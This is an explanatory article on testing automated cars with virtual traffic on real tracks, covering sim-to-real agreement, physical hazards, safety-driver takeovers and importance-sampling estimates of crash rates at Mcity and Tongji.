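A constant offset does not change the correlation, because the formula subtracts the averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², which stops it in 25 m. On the track it starts braking 27 m away and stops 2 m short. On the road it starts 0.15 seconds later, 24 m away, and hits the other car at 4 m/s, about 14 km/h. The correlation between the two position records is above 0.999, higher than any value in the table, even though the car passes on the track and fails on the road.

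The Tongji figures support the claim that traffic moves in broadly the same way on the platform as on the road. Cui and colleagues did not compare pass and fail results, so there is little evidence that a car would pass and fail the same tests in both.

The oscillations are at least as informative as the correlations. Vehicles oscillated more in the mixed tests than in the real drives, which the team attributes to delay and the simplified motion of the background vehicles. The frequency similarity barely reflects this difference, probably because slow, large movements dominate any driving record. But oscillation can change whether a car passes a test. If the time to collision falls smoothly to 2.6 seconds in a real encounter but swings by 0.2 seconds either way in the mixed test, its lowest value in the mixed test is 2.4 seconds. With a pass mark of 2.5 seconds, the car would pass in the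 real encounter but fail in the mixed test. With a pass mark of this kind, extra oscillation mostly produces false alarms.

Comparing the verdicts directly is the obvious remedy. Engineers would run the same encounters on the track with virtual traffic and again with real road users or dummies, and count the four possible outcomes. An invented example with 100 encounters shows why they should report all four:

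| | Passes with real road users | Fails with real road users |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with virtual traffic | 90 | 2 (false confidence) |
| Fails with virtual traffic | 6 (false alarms) | 2 |

The virtual traffic exposed only two of the four real failures. This figure is more useful than the overall agreement between the two kinds of test. They agree in 92 encounters out of 100, but a test that passed every car would agree in 96. Easy encounters raise the overall agreement, so the comparison needs many cases near the boundary between passing and failing.

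It also needs more runs than any of these studies made. If 10 independent pairs all agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 60 pairs the limit is about 5%, and with 300 it is about 1%. The Kona's 10 track runs gave fewer than 10 independent pairs, because they shared two original drives.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs with the full table of outcomes. Their survey of 235 studies suggests that the field is far from having them. Of those studies, 132 make some direct comparison between simulated and real results. Only 34 report a safety outcome, mostly collisions, and eight report pass or fail rates or how often a driver had to take over. They also group measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, the car's motion and safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies use at least two of these four groups, nine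 use at least three, and three use all four.

Those numbers matter because a difference in the sensor data changes a test's verdict only if it changes what the car does, and by enough to cross the pass mark. A study that measures only image quality cannot show whether either happens. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even measuring all four families does not prove the link unless the researchers vary one difference at a time and follow its effect.

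The 28 studies that use on-road vehicle-in-the-loop testing to narrow the gap include a real car by definition. The survey's main caution, that physical equipment is evidence only about the things and conditions that someone actually compared, applies to them too. A real steering rack, for example, supports claims about steering but not about how a virtual pedestrian looks or when it starts to cross. Published results are also difficult for outsiders to check, since 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material.

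### The dangerous cases have no reference

Engineers use virtual traffic for encounters that are too dangerous or too crowded to stage, so no real results exist for those encounters. Every comparison above uses a safe version: a cyclist at walking pace, a Sonata at 30–40 km/h, drivers braking behind a real car that they knew was part of a test. From these, engineers can only infer how closely a virtual test would match reality when a child runs out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. UNECE's guidelines ask anyone who extends results beyond the conditions of the comparison to justify doing so.

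Soft dummies weaken the objection considerably, because engineers can use them to compare real and virtual versions of severe encounters, one or two road users at a time, and check whether the gap between the versions grows with severity. The Smart's deviations grew with speed, at least against simulation, which gives reason to expect the worst agreement in the fastest tests. If the gap stays steady from 20 to 60 km/h, extending the result to 70 km/h is reasonable. If it doubles, the virtual test at 70 km/h should count for little until someone finds the cause.

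Dummies cannot stand in for dense traffic, and nobody can stage the same scene with forty reacting drivers once in real traffic and once in virtual traffic. Researchers can instead check the parts separately, comparing braking, the detection of a cut-in and the responses of simulated drivers. Good results for each part make a good result for the whole more likely but do not guarantee it, because the parts interact. For example, a slight delay and a slightly timid virtual driver may each be harmless but together may make a merge impossible.

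### What small-scale cars can add

Miniature cars offer a cheap way to check whether tests with virtual traffic give the same results as tests with physical traffic. Researchers can run the same encounter with two physical miniatures and with one physical and one virtual miniature. Because miniatures can be allowed to crash, the results can be compared for failures as well as passes. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only nine studies that used small-scale vehicles or robots, and only one that investigated whether such a vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

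Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, describe a suitable platform at Eindhoven University of Technology. One-tenth-scale cars drive in a 7 by 3 m lab area that represents a virtual neighbourhood of 70 by 30 m with crossings, junctions and traffic lights. Overhead tracking measures each car's position, and a projector displays the virtual streets on the floor. Physical and simulated cars can share these streets. The team also trains a neural network on recordings of the physical cars to imitate their motion, because a simple geometric model leaves out tyres, inertia, friction and play in the transmission. Comparing the network with the physical car in the same encounter would directly measure what the hardware contributes.

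Scaling down a car does not scale all of its physics in proportion. If the simulation multiplies every lab distance by ten and leaves time alone, a miniature at 1 m/s becomes a virtual car at 10 m/s. Miniature tyres that brake at 8 m/s² stop the car in about 6 cm, or 0.6 m on the virtual street, while a full-size car with the same grip needs more than 6 m. Engineers can limit the miniature's braking to 0.8 m/s² in software, which corrects the stopping distance, but then the test no longer includes the tyres' limits. Or they can instead run the virtual world about 3.2 times faster than real time, which keeps braking in proportion, but then a 0.1-second delay in the lab becomes 0.32 seconds on the virtual street.

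Small cars are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular full-size car would stop in time. They are better for studying the method, such as how much delay makes the verdicts from real and virtual encounters differ, and whether similar trajectories predict matching verdicts.

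## What stays dangerous when a real car reacts to virtual road users

Researchers can let a miniature car crash and then use it again, but a full-size test vehicle weighs about a tonne or more. When it brakes hard for a virtual pedestrian, the people inside feel the same forces as if the pedestrian were real.

Virtual traffic removes the danger that a car braking too late will hit a person, a dummy or another car. Solmaz claims only this for the tests near Graz, writing that engineers can test emergency braking "without risking a real-world rear-end collision". The claim is sound, because the Ford Mondeo was alone on an enclosed track.

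Other claims go further. Drechsler and colleagues write that their method tests a car "without any risk to equipment, vehicle, or people". Urtasun says "there's no risk in having a virtual drunk driver" cause a head-on collision. The Spanish proving-ground company IDIADA promises in *Vehicle-in-the-loop testing* to guarantee the driver's safety, although its test cars really brake and steer to avoid the virtual hazards. These claims overlook several ways people can still get hurt.

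### Real forces on a real track

Drechsler and colleagues tested a Smart car that drove at up to 50 km/h and had software that could request braking at 9.81 m/s². At that rate, a loose 20 kg computer in the boot pushes forward with a force equal to its weight. The Smart also braked for virtual parked cars that it should have passed.

Unplanned braking is mostly harmless on an empty track, but some teams test several real cars at once. Bolovinou and colleagues had three in their demonstration. In the junction test by Cui and colleagues, one car stopped unexpectedly halfway across. A person driving behind a car that brakes for a virtual road user gets no warning, because the road ahead looks clear. Liu and colleagues use 1.5 seconds as the typical reaction time of a surprised driver. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 m in that time, so a driver following 15 m behind would hit the braking car.

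### How much room a swerve needs

Some tests are meant to make the car swerve. When an oncoming car drifts into the test vehicle's lane, Liu and colleagues expect the test vehicle to change lanes rather than brake. In their medium-risk cases, it has 1.3 to 2.3 seconds to do so.

Suppose the test vehicle accelerates sideways at $a = 4$ m/s² for $T = 1$ second. It moves 2 m and reaches a sideways speed of 4 m/s. It then steers the other way just as hard for another second, which brings the sideways speed back to zero and adds 2 m more. The total is

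$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \left(aT\cdot T - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right) = aT^2 = 4\ \text{m}$$

The swerve moves the car 4 m sideways, which is more than the width of a 3.5 m lane. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of its lane ends up half a metre past the middle of the next one, with its side 35 cm from the far line. If there is a kerb or barrier at that line, the car only just misses it.

The shift grows with the square of $T$. If the car starts to steer back half a second late, it moves 9 m, and if it starts a full second late, about 16 m. The car may also swerve to either side, so a test needs a free width of

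$$W = w + 2\,(aT^2 + m)$$

where $w$ is the car's width and $m$ is a margin for errors in its position and in the map. With a margin of half a metre, the punctual swerve needs about 11 m, or three lanes. The swerve that ends half a second late needs about 21 m, or six lanes. It is safer to plan for the late one, since the test exists to find out whether the software makes mistakes.

The free length has to cover the swerve, the reaction time $t_r$ of a safety driver (the person in the car who can take over) and the braking distance at a deceleration $b$:

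$$L = 2vT + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The table uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², which allows for a wet, worn surface.

| Speed | Swerve | Reaction | Braking | Free length from the start of the swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 13 m | 7 m | 36 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 21 m | 19 m | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 44 m | 33 m | 49 m | 127 m |

The car also needs room to get up to speed, about 80 m more for 80 km/h at an acceleration of 3 m/s². Many university sites are probably too small for that. Trucks need a lower limit on sideways acceleration, because a semi-trailer with a high load can tip over at roughly 4 m/s². If a virtual drunk driver makes such a truck swerve, it could tip over and injure anyone inside.

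### Hazards that virtual traffic adds

On an ordinary test track, drivers can see both what the car is avoiding and what it might hit instead. A virtual road user can make the car swerve towards a real obstacle. Suppose a concrete barrier stands 3 m to the right of the lane, a virtual lorry blocks the lane ahead, and a virtual car fills the lane to the left. The car can only escape to the right. Including the 0.85 m between the car and the lane edge, it has 3.85 m before it touches the barrier, so a 4 m swerve would scrape it.

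A real car could hit a real object while avoiding a virtual road user. In a scripted scenario, engineers can check for this beforehand by marking the area the car could reach by braking or swerving and looking for real objects in it. Traffic that reacts to the car is harder to check, because virtual cars can block the safe side at any moment. The simulator would have to detect this during the run and remove any virtual car that the real car could only avoid dangerously, which would also remove some of the hardest situations from the test.

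A failing data link is another hazard. If the link drops while the test vehicle is braking behind a virtual lorry, and the software treats the missing message as an empty road, the car accelerates. When the link returns half a second later, the lorry reappears much closer and the car brakes as hard as it can. The messages should therefore carry a running counter, so that the software can distinguish an empty list from a missing one. The Smart also depended on the link for its pedal and steering commands, and Drechsler and colleagues do not describe what it would have done without them.

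The simulation can stall even when the link works perfectly. Bolovinou and colleagues report brief slowdowns that put their simulation out of sync with the real cars. If a virtual car moving at 15 m/s freezes for 0.4 seconds and then catches up, it jumps 6 m.

A safety driver who can't see the virtual traffic can't easily tell a correct swerve from a steering fault, because in both cases the car suddenly turns on an empty road. Taking over at every surprise spoils many runs, but a driver who has learned to expect surprises may wait too long when the fault is real. At a sideways speed of 4 m/s, the car moves another 40 cm for each tenth of a second of delay.

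### Crashes on race tracks

There seems to be no published account of a test vehicle hitting something real because it was avoiding a virtual road user. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, found almost no publications that explain in detail why an automated car's software failed. One exception is their account of their own race car, which hit a barrier at speed during a software test in Modena, Italy, in May 2019. The team had tested the software extensively, but the car crashed after a minor change in its environment.

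In October 2020 a self-driving car from the Acronis SIT team turned sharply right at the start of a Roborace event at Thruxton in Britain and drove into the pit wall, injuring nobody. Roborace's 2020 season came close to vehicle-in-the-loop testing, because the cars drove on real tracks littered with virtual objects (The Next Web, 2020). The virtual objects probably had nothing to do with the crash. According to NVIDIA's *Data Makes It Beta*, each event consisted of a race without obstacles followed by one with virtual objects, and the team switched to a substitute car for the second round, which suggests that the crash happened in the first.

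Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (2020) quotes a team engineer, who wrote that the planned path was good and the controller was trying to steer left, but the steering had locked to the right. The fault dated from an earlier lap with a human driver. CarAdvice's *Roborace autonomous car slams into pit-wall before reaching first corner* reports that during that lap the steering signal had apparently become "not a number", the value a computer produces when a calculation has no valid result. A safety check on the planned path would have missed this fault, but comparing the car's measured heading with the plan could have caught it.

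University of Waterloo's *No regrets despite Indy crash* describes a self-driving race car that turned left into a wall on its warm-up lap at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway after its GPS failed. In a test with virtual traffic, a GPS failure can also disable the boundary check that should stop the car.

### Protections and what they cost

No standard procedure for tests with virtual traffic seems to exist, but two published sets of precautions show what careful teams do. Shen and colleagues closed off their part of a shared track in Illinois with cones and tape, kept a safety driver behind the wheel and posted a lookout outside the car. These precautions are a better guide to the danger than the team's statement that the method carries no risk of physical harm to vehicles or pedestrians. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) describes a project in which track marshals could stop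 a prototype at once by radio. The project team controlled which other traffic the prototypes could meet, kept outsiders off their routes, and wrote down everyone's role and what to do in an incident. They also introduced faults on purpose to test the safety measures.

Limiting the car's speed is the simplest protection. One of the two driving systems on the Polaris in Illinois could only command 2 m/s or a stop. A safety driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds can stop a car from that speed within about 3.5 m. But braking takes only 0.4 m, while the car travels 0.9 m during the 455 ms from camera to driving command, so a test at this speed mainly measures software delay. Shen and colleagues mention uncontrolled skids as something a real car would reveal, but a car at 2 m/s is very unlikely to skid.

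**A geofence** is a boundary on the map that triggers a stop when the car is about to cross it. The trigger has to come early enough for the car to stop, so at 50 km/h and 5 m/s² of braking, the last 19 m of track are unusable. A fence to the side can also interrupt a good manoeuvre. If it triggers after 3 m of sideways movement, it cuts off a 4 m swerve before the car has straightened. Engineers can instead put a virtual wall where the real barrier stands, so that the software plans around it. This makes the car less likely to hit the barrier, but it also changes the test by leaving the car less room to escape.

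**An emergency stop on loss of data** needs a limit on how late the data can be. If the limit is too short, ordinary jitter stops the car. With 100 virtual cars, about a quarter of Liu and Feng's messages took longer than 100 ms, so a 100 ms limit would have ended most runs within seconds. With a 300 ms limit, a car at 50 km/h travels 4 m before it starts to brake. The stop can itself be dangerous if real cars are following each other. If two cars at 20 m/s get the signal together, and the front one brakes at 7 m/s² and the rear one at 5 m/s², the rear car needs about 11 m more to stop. It hits the front car if the gap was smaller than that.

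Other abort rules end a run when the satellite position becomes unreliable, a person enters the area, or the car strays too far from its plan. Engineers should set the limits before the first run. If they decide case by case, they may be quicker to abort runs that are going badly, which would make the results look better than they should.

A display can show the safety driver the virtual traffic. The Polaris had a screen on the passenger side of the dashboard, the Graz team used a bird's-eye view, and IDIADA adds the virtual hazards to a live video. With a screen, the driver has to look away from the real road. A virtual-reality headset, which Bolovinou and colleagues plan for their drivers, is worse because it hides the real track completely, so the driver can't see a kerb that is missing from the digital map. A driver wearing one needs a second person with a brake pedal and a clear view.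 A semi-transparent headset like the one Bock and colleagues used in 2007 shows both the real track and the virtual traffic, but theirs washed out in sunlight. A spoken warning, such as "pedestrian from the right", would be a cheap alternative. Any of these aids may also make the driver intervene earlier, because even a virtual child running into the road is alarming.

Keeping people out of the test car protects them and lets engineers run faster, harsher tests. Without a driver's weight, the car brakes only slightly differently. The larger drawback is that nobody on board can correct a fault, so a remote stop has to work every time, and the car has to stop by itself when the radio fails. Tongji's driverless foam car plays the other road user, and Cui and colleagues describe a safety driver who sits in the test vehicle.

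### When the safety driver takes over

A takeover protects people but ends the run before it is clear whether the software would have avoided a collision. Suppose 100 runs include 3 virtual collisions and 12 takeovers. Without the takeovers, there could have been anywhere from 3 to 15 collisions. Discarding the 12 runs gives a collision rate of 3.4%, which is probably too low because drivers tend to take over in the most dangerous situations. Counting all 12 as collisions gives 15%, which is probably too high.

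Cui and colleagues cite statistics that drivers start 77% of takeovers on their own initiative, without a system failure. They conclude that many takeovers are unnecessary. This does not follow from the figure alone, because a driver who prevents an otherwise certain crash also acts on their own initiative.

Their answer is to continue the run in simulation, which they call parallel deduction. When the driver takes over, the car's controller sends the positions and movements at that moment to the traffic simulator, which keeps moving the other road users. The driving software also keeps running, but it now controls a simulated copy of the car while the person drives the real one.

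In an example from Cui and colleagues, the car was turning left at a T-junction when an oncoming car approached. The safety driver braked and let the other car pass at 19 km/h. In the simulated continuation, the software-driven car went first, braking less than the safety driver had, and the oncoming car slowed down to let it through. They conclude that the software could have handled the turn.

The outcome of the left turn depends heavily on the oncoming driver, who yielded in the simulation. If that driver had kept going at 19 km/h (5.3 m/s), the software might have caused a collision. The platform can also produce drivers who refuse to yield. In another test, an oncoming car, virtual or real, sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to get through a junction first. A fairer test would run the left turn many times with both kinds of driver and report how often it ended in a collision.

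Waymo, the US robotaxi company, had already used the idea on public roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulating the seconds after each takeover, starting from what the car and the other road users had really done. This simulation has to include an estimate of what those people would have done next. On a track, the virtual road users can keep their existing driver models, so only the test vehicle has to switch from real to simulated. This is an advantage, but the test no longer includes the real brakes and tyres at the most critical moment.

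Engineers could measure how much this matters by taking runs without a takeover, cutting each recording before the encounter, continuing it in simulation, and comparing the result with what the real car did. If the simulated car often passes where the real car hit something, the simulation cannot reliably show that the software would have passed without a takeover. The method also cannot judge a takeover prompted by something real and unmapped, such as a person walking onto the track.

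### After a virtual collision

Hitting a virtual road user does not slow, spin or damage a real car. The car's software then receives an object inside the car's own outline, which cannot happen on a road, and responds using rules that were not written for this case. When a moving object is less than 6 m away, the Smart's software matches the object's speed, so the Smart could end up following a virtual car from inside it. Other software might brake hard or swerve, which is a real hazard and gives no useful test result.

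Data recorded after the first collision can also distort the scores. The neural network on the Polaris hit 87.5% of the pedestrians who crossed in plain view, yet its average time to reach the goal was only 19.6 seconds. Shen and colleagues recorded 100 seconds for any run that did not reach its goal, so treating collisions the same way would have made the average at least 87.5 seconds. Most of the network's times must therefore come from runs in which the car drove through a virtual pedestrian and continued to the goal.

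Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests of single situations, most of which end when the car collides or when a collision is no longer possible. The problem is harder to avoid in their tests with continuous traffic, in which a real Lincoln drove several laps of Mcity and had various virtual crashes. A real crash at a junction would have blocked the junction, and the drivers behind would have stopped or gone round. After a virtual crash, engineers should bring the car to a gentle stop, clear the virtual traffic around it and restart the driving software, which may still be tracking the car it hit. They should also leave the distance driven between the crash and the restart out of any crash rate.

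Urtasun writes that the method can test how well a truck limits the damage in an unavoidable crash. The track run can measure the speed and angle at contact under real braking, but a crash model still has to supply the damage and the vehicles' final positions.

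## Choosing test situations and estimating how often the car fails

A virtual collision damages nothing, so engineers could in principle let a test vehicle crash enough times to measure how often it fails. But this would take a long time, because a real car needs a full minute to drive through a minute of traffic, while a simulation can run on many computers at once. Liu and colleagues put the human crash rate in Michigan at 3 per million miles. At 30 mph (48 km/h), the speed limit in their tests, a car as safe as the average driver would have to drive day and night for about 15 months per crash. IEEE Spectrum gives a rate of one fatal crash per 160 million km, which is almost 200 years of non-stop driving at highway speed. Engineers would have to start over for each new car design.

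Ordinary virtual traffic therefore wastes most of a track day, so engineers have to choose which situations the car faces. The right choice depends on whether they want to test the car on a fixed list of situations, search for failures, or estimate how often it would fail on the road.

### Checking, searching and estimating

Liu and colleagues designed a pass-or-fail test like a driving exam. They chose 14 common situations, such as a cut-in or a left turn across oncoming traffic, and graded the cases in each by how hard the car would have to brake. A cut-in is medium risk if only 1% to 10% of drivers in recorded cut-ins braked that hard, and high risk if fewer than 1% did. They ran each case three times in simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving program, which failed a situation if any run ended in a collision. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations. It failed the left turn although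 it collided in only 2.6% of the left-turn runs.

In the 2025 version of the study, Liu and colleagues also reported six passes, but Autoware failed the cut-in and passed the left turn, the reverse of the later result. Between the two versions, the team changed the set of cases, going from 46 to 36 cut-ins and from 53 to 91 left turns. The additional left turns probably don't explain the later left-turn failure by themselves, because at a collision rate of 2.6% per run, the 159 earlier left-turn runs would very likely have included a collision too. Whether a car passes depends heavily on which cases are tested.

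In a search, engineers change the traffic until the car fails, which gives developers a list of weaknesses to fix. It doesn't matter much for this purpose if some of the situations are far-fetched. But because they can be, the number of failures found doesn't show how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic.

Estimating how often the car fails requires both dangerous test situations and a record of how common they are in real traffic. This is the hardest of the three aims, and the only one that allows a comparison with human drivers.

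### Natural traffic with occasional hostile moves

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) proposed traffic in which the virtual drivers mostly behave like the people in recordings of real driving. At a few selected moments, one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in too close.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic program that the Michigan group built on SUMO for this purpose. Each hostile move has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. A rear-end collision, for example, becomes possible when a virtual driver is within 20 m of a vehicle that is at least 5 m/s slower. A neural network, trained by trial and error, raises the probability of hostile moves when they are most likely to expose a failure.

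Crashes are now far too frequent, so the software has to undo the exaggeration. It gives every run a weight, the natural probability of what happened divided by its probability in the test. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With $n$ runs, the estimated crash probability is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,A_i$$

where $x_i$ is the situation in run $i$, $p$ is its natural probability, $q$ is its probability in the test, and $A_i$ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not.

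Take a dangerous cut-in that occurs naturally in 1 of 10,000 passes along a stretch of road. The test forces it in 1 of 10. Each crash after a forced cut-in then has the weight

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

In 1,000 runs the car meets 100 cut-ins and crashes in 20 of them. Cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in these runs as in natural traffic, so the 20 crashes count as 0.02 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.00002, or 2 crashes per 100,000 passes. Multiplying the natural cut-in frequency of 1 in 10,000 by the 20% chance of crashing in a cut-in gives the same result.

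In natural traffic, 20 crashes would have taken about a million passes. At one minute per pass, including the drive back to the start, that is almost two years of nonstop testing, compared with 17 hours for the 1,000 runs. The estimated crash rate is still uncertain. With 20 crashes in 100 cut-ins, the true share of cut-ins that end in a crash could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which puts the crash rate between about 1.3 and 2.9 per 100,000 passes.

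Although all 20 crashes came from the 100 cut-ins, it is useful to run the other 900 passes with the real car rather than in simulation, because they can reveal failures the engineers didn't expect. An ordinary pass has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.1, because such passes are slightly rarer in the test than in natural traffic. A single crash in an ordinary pass would add 111 per 100,000 to the estimate, more than 50 times the contribution of all the cut-ins. The engineers would learn something important about the car, but they would need many more runs to estimate how often such crashes happen, because they would have seen only one.

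### How the estimate goes wrong

The estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of the dangerous cut-in in real traffic. Suppose the car fails in 20% of test runs with the cut-in, and the cut-in is assumed to occur in 1 of 10,000 passes. The estimate is then 2 failures per 100,000 passes. If the cut-in really occurs in 1 of 2,000 passes, the true rate is 10 per 100,000, five times the estimate. More test runs won't reveal this error, because they only make the 20% figure more precise.

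The frequency of rare events is also hard to estimate from recordings. Liu and colleagues took their natural frequencies from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A type of cut-in that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about once in that sample, and its true frequency could then be five times higher or many times lower than the estimate. An earlier study extracted 414,770 cut-ins from instrumented cars around Ann Arbor. The same type would appear about 41 times in a sample of that size, which narrows the error to roughly 30%, but the estimate would still apply only to Ann Arbor's roads and drivers.

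Reweighting corrects for how often a situation occurs, but not for unrealistic behavior by the virtual drivers in it. In the cut-in tests at Michigan, the other car keeps a constant speed as it changes lanes. If real drivers often accelerated out of the way, and this prevented half of the 20 crashes, the estimate would be twice the true rate. The estimate can also be too low. When the test vehicle brakes for the cut-in, an attentive simulated driver behind it stops in time where a distracted person might not, so the count misses the rear-end crash.

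The choice of situations depends on a model too. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) rank each situation by its difficulty multiplied by how often it occurs. This avoids using track time on very rare emergencies. But nobody knows in advance which situations will be difficult for the car under test, so they estimate difficulty using a car-following formula fitted to human drivers. A car with unusual weaknesses may fail in situations that the formula handles easily.

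For this reason the method also draws a few tests from outside the chosen set. In the cut-in study, the set held 184 of 3,420 combinations of gap and speed difference, and 5% of the tests came from the remaining 3,236. A common cut-in that makes up 1 in 1,000 of all natural ones would have a weight of about 65 if drawn from outside the set. One crash in that test, in a series of 51, would push the estimated crash probability to 127%, which is impossible. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the series, but any one short series can be badly off if the stand-in was a poor choice.

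The problem grows with the number of cars and the length of the run. If the test changes the probabilities at 20 successive moments, the 20 weights multiply, so a factor of two at each moment becomes a factor of about a million. The estimate then depends on a few runs with very large weights. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that this causes severe inefficiency in complex scenes. That is a good reason to keep hostile moves sparse, because the weight is 1 whenever the traffic behaves naturally.

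### The Driving Intelligence Test at Mcity

Liu and colleagues applied the method to whole trips, in a test they call the Driving Intelligence Test. Autoware drove laps of a simulated Mcity that included signalled junctions, roundabouts and an urban main road. Each lap ended at the finish or in a crash. After about 3,500 laps, the reweighted estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

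Sun and colleagues had published a different estimate for the same software in the same simulated town.

| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Laps | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware, crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human drivers, crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Ratio | about 2,200 | about 1,000 |

The computing time is identical for very different numbers of laps, which suggests that one of the figures was left over from the other paper. More than half of the drop in the ratio comes from the new human rate. The choice of human rate hardly matters for Autoware, which is far worse than a person by either one, but it could decide whether a car close to the human rate looks safer or more dangerous than people. Minor bumps could also decide this, because the simulation counts contacts below 5 mph,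 many of which human drivers would never report.

The team also checked its virtual drivers, which crashed 2.93 times per million miles in traffic without an automated car, against 3.00 in the Michigan data. This agreement is at least partly a product of tuning, because Sun and colleagues explain that they set the probabilities of hostile moves so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics. It also does not establish whether the virtual drivers behave like people in the last seconds before a crash, and Liu and colleagues name the realism of human behaviour as one of the two main gaps between their simulation and reality.

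They then repeated the test on the real track with a Lincoln running Autoware. The team shows one altered image from the Lincoln's front camera beside the original, but these laps bypassed perception. They mention "multiple test laps" with a variety of crashes similar to those in simulation, but don't give the number of laps or a crash rate for the real car, and the rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles comes from simulation.

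In one of the crashes, the Lincoln collided with the virtual red-light runner. The Lincoln had the right of way, but Liu and colleagues argue that it could still have avoided the crash by acting earlier. Autoware had shown the same weakness in simulation. When it had priority at a roundabout, it responded to an aggressive driver only once the other car had entered its path. A few track laps were enough to confirm that a fault found in simulation also leads to a crash with real brakes. Simulation had exposed other faults too. In a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path when another car encroached slightly, then stopped permanently. This fault depended on the exact positions of the two cars, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it.

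Testers could have measured Autoware's crash rate in a real car without much help from hostile traffic. At one crash per 332 miles and 30 mph, it would crash about every 11 hours, so 20 crashes would take about 220 hours of driving. For a car as safe as a human driver, 20 crashes would take 25 years. Hostile traffic is therefore most useful for testing safe cars, and a method that made testing 1,000 times faster would cut the 25 years to about nine days.

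### "1,000 to 100,000 times faster"

Mcity's *Combining real and virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018) announced that augmented reality could speed up the testing of automated vehicles by 1,000 to 100,000 times, depending on the scenario.

Putting virtual cars around a real one can't produce such a factor by itself, because the real car drives no faster. Liu and Feng, who wrote the white paper behind the announcement, finished their project report on the platform two months later. The only set scenario it adds to the rail crossing and the red-light runner is a vehicle that requests a green light. They report no measured speed-up and treat faster testing as something that would need "some accelerated evaluation approach" on top of the platform.

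The most likely origin is Mcity's *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), published a year earlier, which gives a range of 300 to 100,000 for importance sampling. Other Michigan researchers had analysed 25.2 million miles of recorded driving, simulated its risky moments, and compared the accelerated results with simulations of ordinary driving rather than track tests. They did this for two manoeuvres, in which the automated car followed a human driver or a human driver merged in front of it.

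Digital Engineering's *Mcity Adds Augmented Reality to Driverless Car Testing Roadmap* suggests a second way to get such figures. It says the platform can generate on demand a situation that might happen once in millions of miles. If an event occurs naturally once in a million miles and the test stages it every 10 miles, the car encounters it 100,000 times as often in the test. Turning those encounters into a crash rate still requires the event's natural frequency and the reweighting.

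The case studies in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) compare how many tests are needed to reach the same precision with natural and with chosen situations. The factor between the two numbers varies widely from one case study to another.

| Manoeuvre | Failure counted | Natural tests | Chosen tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
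| Cut-in | crash | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 |
| Motorway exit | missed exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 |
| Following a car for 30 s | crash | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 |

Every car in these studies was a computer model. The factor refers to the number of tests, so it should also hold on a track if a real car fails in roughly the same situations as the stand-in, which is doubtful. Tsinghua University describes a later test of the same kind in which a real car running Autoware drove among virtual traffic on a 4 km highway and on urban test tracks in the United States. However, the factor of 1,000 to 100,000 given there is for the simulated evaluation.

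The wide range of possible speed-ups matters more than the highest value. Mcity estimated in 2017 that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show with 80% confidence that automated cars are 90% safer than human drivers. A speed-up of 100,000 would reduce this to 110,000 miles, or about five months of non-stop driving at 30 mph. A speed-up of 300 would leave 37 million miles, which would take one car 140 years at the same speed.

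Track miles also don't convert to road miles at a single rate. *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment* (2021), from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, describes a project to combine hostile traffic with a real car at a Michigan proving ground, so that track miles can be converted approximately into equivalent miles on public roads. The conversion can hold for crashes that the hostile drivers provoke. For failures they don't provoke, such as software that freezes after two hours, a track mile counts as at most one road mile.

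### The search at Tongji

Cui and colleagues use hostile drivers to search for failures. The test vehicle's position, speed and acceleration go to a program in the cloud, which picks some of the surrounding cars and makes them overtake aggressively, straddle lanes, change lanes repeatedly or brake suddenly. These can be virtual cars or real ones on the test site. If the test vehicle copes well, the program makes these cars drive more aggressively.

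In the adversarial runs, the time to collision was below 2.5 seconds 5.80% of the time, compared with 2.64% before. Cui and colleagues conclude that this substantially improves the efficiency of safety validation. The traffic did become more dangerous, but a factor of 2.2 is small compared with the factors claimed at Michigan. It also measures only exposure to danger, so a car that handled every dangerous moment well would produce the same increase.

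The two examples described are more informative. One is the run in which an oncoming car sped up to get through a junction first. The driving software was turning left and did not slow down to yield, because it was nearer to the point where the paths crossed and counted on going first. In the other, the driving software merged in front of a car that was accelerating hard and left too little room, and the two cars scraped sides. Both failures involve the assumption that other drivers will respect a gap, and a developer can work on that assumption directly.

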